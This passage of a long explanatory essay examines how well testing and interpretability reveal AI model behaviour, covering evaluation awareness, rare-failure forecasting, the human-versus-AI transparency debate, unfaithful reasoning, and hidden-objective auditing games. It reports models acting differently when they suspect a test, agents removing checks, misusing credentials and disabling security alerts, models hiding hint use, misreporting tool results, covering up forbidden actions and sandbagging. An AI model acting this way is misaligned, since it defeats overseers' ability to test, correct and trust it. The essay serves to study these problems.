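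A later study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found much higher rates in a safety test of six OpenAI models. In 57% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, they wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them. In similar real work they wrote this in 5% to 24% of cases, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13% for Claude because the tests were different. But other evidence also suggests that more capable models recognize tests more often. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at recognizing them, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the same trend across generations.

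Looking only at what models write probably misses some cases in which they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six openly available models it covers represented tests and real use differently internally. This doesn't prove that they acted on the difference. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also discusses the possibility that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

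Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well when it noticed it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with noticing tests, it misbehaved more in some cases, but still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. OpenAI's six models behaved worse in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

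Hsu and Arnesen think the reason may be that the models guessed the test's purpose wrongly. It measured whether they respected warnings, but some guessed that it measured whether they could resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A model that guessed this might well ignore a genuine warning. The models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly and in 23% when they made the opposite guess. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or incorrect purpose had large effects in opposite directions. The study covered only six models from one company, and the test only approximately matched the real work.

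A small change to the rule of three shows what recognition could cost. Suppose that a model never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of them at random. Only the other tests are informative, so the limit becomes:

failure rate when it suspects nothing < 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognizes 80% of the tests as tests, 10,000 clean tests count as only 2,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. If it recognizes all of them, no number of tests can show how it behaves in real use. A staged emergency is probably easier to recognize as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so the most important tests could be the least informative.

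### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each request produces a harmful answer, even if the model normally refuses. It then uses extreme value theory to forecast rare failures, as engineers do to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

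The method converts each chance p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Higher scores mean riskier requests. In theory, the highest score should rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to a larger number of requests. If the chance is 1 in 10^k, one possible pattern is for k to halve at each step, since this always adds the same amount (ln 2) to the score. The numbers in this table are invented to show such a pattern:

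| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no harmful answers and might think the model was safe. But the trend shows that harmful answers are likely with many more requests.

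Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly used the model's own token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

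These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the sample, while companies may need to forecast for a million times as many. They also depend on the first of the four assumptions, because the sample and the later requests came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt and that people will find new uses for a model. The method also needs someone to name the harmful behaviour in advance, so it helps with failures whose details are unpredictable, but not with unpredictable kinds of failure.

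Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models to study the chance of a harmful answer to a single request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they collected one answer to each, taking the most likely token every time. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

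Another program judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower result for Olmo suggests that the program wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made a version of each model that was more likely to misbehave, by adjusting the numbers passing through the network. They collected harmful answers from this version and gave each one a weight:

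weight = chance that the original model writes it ÷ chance that the altered model writes it

The researchers altered the model to give harmful answers more often, then weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model writes an answer one time in 10 and the original would write it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original with no harmful answers would rule out only rates above 6 in 1,000. The researchers needed access to the network's internals, but they didn't have to understand how it produced the answers.

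Developers can also search for failures directly. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to try to make its models misbehave. According to Infobae, these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records. In a separate case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on the office messaging service Slack, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. Such searches can turn up failures that nobody had listed, but they don't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

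### What knowledge of the mechanism could add

A computer circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers can receive about 3 × 10^38 different pairs of numbers. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. But the simplest such circuit is a chain of 64 identical units, each of which adds two digits and a carry. A unit has only eight possible inputs, so engineers can test all the units with 512 checks and then check that they are connected correctly. Because the engineers know the mechanism, they can draw a conclusion about every possible sum without testing each one.

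Nobody can break a large language model down like this, but partial knowledge would still help developers decide what to test, as it would have helped TeGenero. If Pomerleau had known that his network was following the grass, he could have predicted the swerve without driving near a bridge. Knowing the mechanism could also show whether two failures share a cause, or whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Auditors with access to a model's internals have begun to look for signs of the latter.

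Even if we know that a network follows the grass, we still need data about its use to estimate how often it will fail, because we don't know how many bridges a driver will cross. Explaining one part of a network also doesn't rule out a fault in another part.

An explanation of a design can be correct even if the finished product doesn't match it. Intel's engineers knew how their Pentium chip was supposed to divide numbers, using a table of values stored on the chip, but five of the entries were missing by mistake. Intel's tests before release missed the error, which the company estimated would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault in 1994, when his calculations with prime numbers gave answers that didn't agree.

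## Human brains and the grounds for trusting people

At a summit in Geneva in May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI's failure to understand its models was an argument against releasing more powerful ones. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, "and yet we know you can, like, follow some rules". He added that people can ask Thompson to explain why he thinks something, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

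Altman's two claims about people need different evidence. We find out whether someone follows rules by watching what they do, much as we would test a machine from outside. An explanation is harder to check, because it can sound sensible and still have nothing to do with what caused the decision.

Altman also said that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized". In 2024 those systems were mostly chatbots, and the Hugging Face incident two years later suggests that this is less true of agents. Later in the interview, he called it a mistake to assume that AI systems think like humans, and said he tries to regard them as "an alien intelligence". That seems wise, but it weakens his comparison, because people trust each other in large part because they are the same kind of creature.

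### The double standard dispute

Philosophers had been arguing about a version of Altman's comparison for several years. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that critics of AI demand a kind of openness that people can't provide. A loan officer can give a reason for rejecting an applicant, but may have reacted to their scruffy clothes without knowing it. Judges give reasons too, but psychologists have found that hostile publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and appeal courts rarely question a trial judge's opinion of which witnesses told the truth.

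Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining what something does. We can refer to its physical make-up, its design (what the parts are for), or its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would be far longer and wouldn't help anyone.

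People justify their decisions by citing their beliefs and desires, and nobody expects judges to explain their rulings in terms of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines should give roughly the same kind of explanation, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. For example, a car insurer's system could tell a driver that they would have got the lowest price if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night.

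They think important decisions should get regular independent checks, whoever or whatever makes them. They object to rules that apply only to machines, such as a House of Lords committee's suggestion in 2018 that some uses of neural networks may need to be delayed until their decisions can be fully explained. If a network would make better decisions than the people it replaces, the delay does harm. Their one exception is that it might be right to demand more of machines if machines could become far more accurate and less biased than people.

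The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified. One of their arguments uses the crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia in 2018, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the aircraft's software a wrong reading, and the software pushed the nose down. Explaining this in terms of beliefs and desires, by saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. To do that, engineers had to know that the software relied on a single sensor.

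Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations of this kind also matter for people. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a desire to insult people does. But we can rarely explain a person's decisions by the wiring of their brain, and we can't easily rewire it. We choose how to design a machine, so we are more responsible for what it does and have more reason to find out how it works.

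However, the Boeing software was an ordinary program that engineers had written. The engineers who build a neural network can describe its architecture in full detail and still not know what its weights compute. So this argument gives a good reason to want an explanation of the mechanism, but doesn't show that one is available.

Their other argument is about networks themselves. Suppose that a network looks for dogs in pictures made of 1,200 pixels, with colour values x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, and that its answer depends heavily on this quantity:

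x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to the formula. The formula is invented, but real networks calculate things that are just as hard to put into words. A second program could produce a readable approximation, but nobody could be sure it was faithful to the network. So the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues want may not exist for some networks.

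Zerilli has argued elsewhere that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a machine's decisions as well as people's explanations predict their own decisions. This is a fair test, but Peters knew of no study that had carried it out when he discussed it in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022).

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that we should ask more of machines than of people even if both are equally opaque. Human brains evolved slowly in similar surroundings, so whatever is hidden in one person is much like what is hidden in another. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Human prejudices are also fairly predictable, while an AI system might develop unfamiliar ones and hide them better. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do, but he admits that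 one can doubt whether AI poses that sort of danger.

Hill gives little evidence that AI systems are this varied, but D'Amour and colleagues provide some. They found that networks with the same training and nearly the same test scores could have different hidden faults.

This is less of a double standard than it looks. Hill would apply the same rule to a strange new kind of human whose hidden motives varied as much as those of AI systems. Zerilli and colleagues would set the standard by how much is at stake. They deny that algorithms are a special case because of their wide reach, since a supreme court's ruling can also bind a whole country. But supreme courts hear arguments in public and publish their reasons, so by the same standard, a model that makes decisions about millions of people should face checks at least as demanding.

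In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. If so, people treat the two differently for a bad reason, though there could still be good reasons to do so.

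### Why people trust each other

People trusted each other long before anyone knew that brains contained neurons, so they must have had other grounds. At least four seem important.

People share a biology and much of their upbringing, so we can learn a lot about a person from a short test. A British driving test needs only about 40 minutes because the examiner already knows, for example, that the learner can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, doesn't want to die and will drive in Wales much as they do in Kent. We would learn much less from a self-driving car passing the same test.

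Knowing how people behave is a poor guide to what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Language models learn from human writing, so they have picked up our vocabulary and many of our ideas about right and wrong, and Belrose and Pope think developers can control a network better than parents can control a child. But Go programs that could beat the best human players lost to a trick that beginners can learn to avoid. GPT-4o began to recommend enslaving humanity after learning to write insecure code, whereas many human programmers write insecure code without coming to hold such views.

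We also trust people because we have known them for a long time. We give an old friend the house keys because we have seen how they behave when they are tired, broke or angry. A widely used AI model produces far more behaviour to observe than a person does. Someone who has 20 conversations a day for 50 years has 365,000 of them, and a model with 100 million conversations a day has that many in about five minutes. But most users see only their own conversations, and nobody reads more than a small share of them all. A company may also replace its model within months, whereas an old friend changes slowly.

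Most people can't do much damage by themselves. They can be in only one place at a time, they have to sleep, and they need help from others to do anything large. We trust people less when one person could do great harm. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. So people aren't always comfortable with the opacity of the human brain, and when they can't rule out a hidden danger, they limit what one person can do.

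Developers can limit an AI agent in a similar way, for example by making it ask permission before it spends money or deletes files. This is probably the easiest of the four grounds to recreate. It is also easy to lose, because agents are more useful with more access and a company can run many copies of a model with the same faults.

Finally, people can be punished. A dishonest accountant risks prison, and a careless one risks losing clients. Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that algorithms don't face these risks, and answered that a machine doesn't need an incentive to behave well because it has no incentive to behave badly. That may be true of a program that assesses loan applications, but it is less convincing for models that learn by trying to get a high score, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests.

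Training can discourage bad behaviour only when somebody detects it, and no one has shown that the threat of retraining deters a model as the threat of prison deters an accountant. The law can still punish the company, which gives it a reason to be careful, but how much that helps depends on whether the company can find the fault in time.

### How well people explain themselves

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review of evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their own experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose those further to the right more often, with shares of 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% from left to right. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly all the shoppers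 denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their own behaviour with the same theories they would use to explain a stranger's. In several experiments, outsiders who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as the participants. If participants could observe the causes of their own behaviour, they should have explained it better than the outsiders did.

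Other psychologists thought this was too pessimistic. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they work on a problem, and that they go wrong mainly when somebody later asks them why they did something. For example, someone doing long division aloud is probably describing the steps they are actually following.

In a 2005 choice blindness experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed something odd. Many people justified a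 choice they hadn't made. One man praised the earrings of a woman he had rejected, though the one he had chosen wore none.

These choices were minor, so the rates may not apply to important decisions, where people would be more likely to notice that they had been given the wrong option. But the experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation can have nothing to do with the original choice.

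Peters argues that these explanations are still worth having, because people tend to live up to them. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will complain, so she has a reason to make experience count from then on, even if it had little to do with her first decision. Some evidence supports this. In follow-ups to the face experiment, people who had defended the wrong photograph tended to choose it later. Others who had unknowingly argued against their own political opinion often still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

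An explanation can therefore be wrong about a past decision and still help to predict future ones. Peters thinks this sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than those of a network whose explanations come from a separate program, because that program can't change what the network does. He also argues that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, so they must usually act on the reasons they give. This argument is weaker, because few people see enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice a pattern. Giving a reason can also make later decisions worse, if it leads people to stick to a bad reason that they made up on the spot.

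### How well models explain themselves

Peters was writing about programs that explain a network from outside. Language models can describe their own reasoning, and what they write can affect what they do next, because each new token becomes part of the input. If a model gives a reason early in a conversation, it may well stick to it later. But the explanation doesn't change the weights, so the next user's conversation usually starts without it.

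In 2025 Anthropic published two studies of how accurate these descriptions are. In one, researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the total, while another calculated its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

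The model had probably learned to do sums from one part of its training and to explain them from another, and nothing in that training had made the explanations match the method. The researchers traced the model's steps using a simplified substitute for it, so they may have missed some, but the steps they found were clearly different from the school method. Similarly, a native English speaker who says "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus" will often invent a rule if asked why.

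The other study looked at models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

The researchers also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that would still score points. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time. In five of the six versions, their written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases, so someone who relied on that reasoning would almost never have learned that the models were cheating.

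Claude's 25% is not comparable to the 26% of swaps that people noticed, because the hint study measured whether a model mentioned something that had influenced it, while the Swedish experiment measured whether people noticed a trick. The model could also easily use the hints without writing about them. Later research suggests that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, much as Ericsson and Simon would have expected of a person doing long division.

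By 2026, researchers generally treated written reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, relied on it to count how often OpenAI's models suspected a test. A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model won't cheat. Many researchers also advise against penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, because the models might learn to carry out bad plans without writing them down.

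Altman was right that we can ask people to explain themselves, but their explanations are so often wrong that this can't be the main reason we trust them. His point about following rules is stronger.

### A microprocessor and a worm

Altman's comparison also raises the question of how much knowing everything about a brain, neuron by neuron, would help. Nobody has such complete data on a human brain, but researchers have something like it for a computer chip and are getting closer for a small worm.

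Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods for studying brains on the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and other early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and engineers understand it completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, works out what it means, does the arithmetic and stores the result. The researchers used a simulation that showed the state of every transistor and wire while the chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They wanted to know whether the neuroscience methods would lead them to the description engineers already had.

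Neuroscientists learn a lot from brain injuries, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that aren't specific to any game, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this test that one of them was specifically for Donkey Kong.

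Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, as some neurons in the eye and brain respond to light, but the researchers knew these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms that looked somewhat like brain waves but were only a by-product of the computation. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors at once did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These are real parts of how the chip works, but they are far from explaining how it runs a game.

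The study doesn't prove that better methods would fail. Jonas and Kording used standard techniques, and only on the first moments of three games. They thought that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as a particular sum. They also point out that testing for a structure is fairly easy once someone has guessed that it might be there. *Connectomes*, a review of brain mapping, uses the same comparison to argue that nobody could work out how a microprocessor functions without a detailed wiring diagram. Both papers can be right, since a wiring diagram may be necessary but not sufficient.

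The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986, but it had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) described the published versions as neither accurate nor complete and presented a better one. More complete maps followed. Yet researchers still don't know what many of the neurons do, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024).

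Researchers have made progress, especially on how the worm moves. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, some features of the wiring reliably indicate how the neurons work together, particularly in the circuits for crawling. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that choose between common movements, but notes that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles make decisions together.

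One reason is that the wiring map omits some of the ways neurons communicate. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on individual neurons and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on the wiring had predicted, partly because neurons also communicate outside the mapped connections. The electron microscopes used to make such maps don't show all these forms of communication (*Disentangling how the brain is wired*).

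Developers of neural networks don't have this problem, because the weights and architecture describe the network completely. Their position is closer to that of Jonas and Kording, who had complete data and could try any experiment. But the chip's designers had built it from separate units with known purposes, and Jonas and Kording could look up the right answer in a textbook. Training doesn't have to produce such units, and no textbook explains how a language model works. Complete data therefore helps researchers a great deal, but it doesn't mean that anyone understands the network or soon will.

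Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on systems that people already understand. Researchers who study neural networks can do the same by building small networks that follow a known procedure and checking whether their methods can find it.

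## What looking inside networks has revealed

Much as Jonas and Kording recommended, researchers have practised on networks small enough to decode almost completely. They have also found parts of the mechanism in large language models. It is less clear how often anyone has learned something important this way that they couldn't have learned by testing the network from outside.

### The asthma rule

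In the mid-1990s, American researchers were using hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Their neural network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. It made better predictions than the simpler model in which researchers noticed the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, advised against using it on patients. People could work around the asthma rule once they knew about it, but he was more worried that the network had learned other dangerous rules that nobody had noticed.

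In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the records, which covered 14,199 patients, with a method that people can read. It gives a score to each of 46 facts about a patient, and to a few pairs of facts, and adds them up:

log of the odds of dying = constant + score for age + score for asthma + … + scores for pairs

Because the scores add up on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the odds. For example, a patient with a 20% chance of dying has odds of 1 to 4. If the score for asthma halved the odds, they would be 1 to 8, which is a chance of about 11%.

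A doctor can look at each score separately. The scores included the asthma rule, and the model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably because those patients got prompt care as well. The researchers could correct these scores without changing the rest. The model still ranked patients by risk about as accurately as the more opaque methods the researchers compared it with.

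Someone could also have found the asthma rule without looking inside the model, by changing a patient's asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and watching the predicted risk fall. A computer could quickly try this for all 46 facts and all 1,035 pairs of them. So for a model with so few labelled inputs, reading it mainly saves people from guessing what to test. Either way, someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see that the rule was dangerous.

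Caruana's readable model replaced the neural network without explaining it. Language models accept any text as input, and nobody has found a readable replacement that works as well as they do.

### A network that adds on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues published an unusually complete explanation of a trained network. The network had learned modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. The network used the numbers 0 to 112 and wrapped around to 0 at 113, so 100 plus 20 was 7. The network had a single layer of the kind used in language models and more than 200,000 weights.

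Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it worked roughly as follows:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k* ÷ 113, and *k* is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers together. By a rule from school trigonometry, this gives the position of their sum: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), with a similar rule for the sine.
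3. It scores every possible answer *c* by how close it is to that position, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of *k* at once and adds up the scores.

The table shows why the network needs more than one value of *k*. It gives the scores of three possible answers to 100 plus 20, using the network's five values of *k*. The table leaves out the fact that the network gives some of these values more weight than others.

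| *k* | Answer 7 (correct) | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

With *k* = 14 alone, the network could barely distinguish 7 from 15. Only the correct answer scores 1 for every value of *k*, so its total is easily the highest.

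The first clue was a regular wave pattern in the weights applied to the input numbers. To check their explanation, the researchers removed the five waves from the network's activity, and the network could no longer add. When they kept the waves and removed nearly everything else, it performed slightly better than before.

This network also showed grokking. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon memorised them, then thousands of steps later it suddenly got the rest right too. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network was using the circle method at each step. They found that its use had been growing steadily long before the scores on new sums improved, so those scores alone would not have revealed the change.

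Ziming Zhong and colleagues later trained similar networks on the same task and found that some used a different method, based on the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The two kinds of network could give the same answers, so no one could tell from correct answers alone which method a network used.

These findings add to what behaviour shows, but the task was well suited to this kind of analysis. Mathematicians already had the trigonometry needed to recognise the answer, and every input was one of 12,769 pairs. Researchers explained much less of Claude, a much larger network, when they traced how it added 36 and 59.

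### The auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether investigators could find a hidden objective in a version of Claude. The researchers had planted the objective, so they knew the right answer.

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained Claude on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to avoid admitting that it was doing so. Claude also began to exploit quirks it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

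Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

The game shows that more access helps, but not how much studying the weights contributed. One of the tools that helped was a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona". But the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents stating the quirks in plain English. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

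The researchers later tried other techniques on the same model, this time knowing the answer. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. It had learned not to reveal its secret when writing as the assistant, but could reveal it when writing as the user.

In later tests, questioning models has mostly worked better than reading their internals. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide facts, such as a secret word, and compared ways to uncover them. The best methods usually involved writing the first few words of the model's answer and letting it finish. Reading the model's internals also helped, but generally less.

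AuditBench, a set of tests from 2026, has 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, that they don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models using different tools. It did best with tools that generated many varied questions, though tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped. Some of the tools for looking inside gave useful information in separate trials, but the agent used it poorly, so a more skilful investigator might do better with them.

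The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game in 2025, in which one team trained models to do badly on purpose and another tried to identify them. Questioning the models failed because they imitated weaker models convincingly. Examining their internals looked more promising but was still unreliable. Training the models briefly on a correct example restored their full ability, but this sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming on purpose, so the test could wrongly implicate them.

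In all these studies, researchers had planted the behaviour, usually with a fairly short period of extra training. Objectives that arise during ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

### Internals in safety assessments

By 2026 Anthropic was routinely examining the internals of its models before releasing them. Its February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases in which a software tool returned an unexpected answer and the model reported the expected one as if the tool had returned it. Researchers traced some of the model's steps and found that it had already computed an answer internally, which then outweighed the tool's result. Comparing the tool's answer with the model's report would have shown that the report was false, but not why the model gave it.

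Two months later, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview described rare cases in which early versions of the model did something forbidden and then seemed to cover it up. The model's written reasoning often didn't make clear whether it knew it was being deceptive. Researchers found that components connected with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and took this as evidence that the model knew.

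That evidence is suggestive, but the labels on such components are educated guesses. Researchers look at the texts that activate a component and try to identify what they have in common. A component that responds to concealment might respond equally to a detective story. Its activity would then show that concealment was relevant to the model's situation, not that the model intended it. Experiments that turn a component up or down, like those on the toxic persona, help distinguish these possibilities. The company also made the assessments itself, and outsiders can't check most of the work.

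Google uses a simpler method to catch people misusing Gemini. A probe takes numbers from inside the model, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. If the total is high, the request may be for something like help with a cyberattack. Engineers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. A probe can be accurate and take little compute without showing how the model works, so its success is stronger evidence that access to internals is useful than that mechanistic understanding is.

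### The case against looking for mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. They see neural networks as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from a great many weak connections between their parts. They point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and that few psychologists try to explain what somebody does by adding up each neuron's contribution.

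They also point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph, or roughly a kilobyte, in mind. Going from a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking the description by a factor of a billion. If this were possible without losing much, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to begin with. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

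An explanation of a network could be useful even if it were too long for anyone to keep in mind, as long as people or software could find the part that matters for a given question. Doctors can't keep all of medicine in mind either, but they can look up the page on asthma.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation of what a network usually does leaves out the rare exceptions, which are often what make a system dangerous. An accurate summary of how KataGo plays might well have left out its trouble with rings. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that seemed to do a particular task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts did it less well, so other parts must also have been involved.

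Hendrycks and Hiscott list other disappointments. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. In another study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but that meaning seemed to change when researchers tried a different collection of sentences.

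Their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. The explanation of how a network performs modular addition has held up well for the network it describes, and a month after they published, OpenAI found components that controlled emergent misalignment. But they are right that researchers have often announced a neat explanation and then found exceptions.

They recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This also involves looking inside the network, so the disagreement is partly about which level to study. Models often behave much the same when researchers remove whole layers, according to AI Frontiers, which suggests that individual parts may matter less than how they work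 together.

### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

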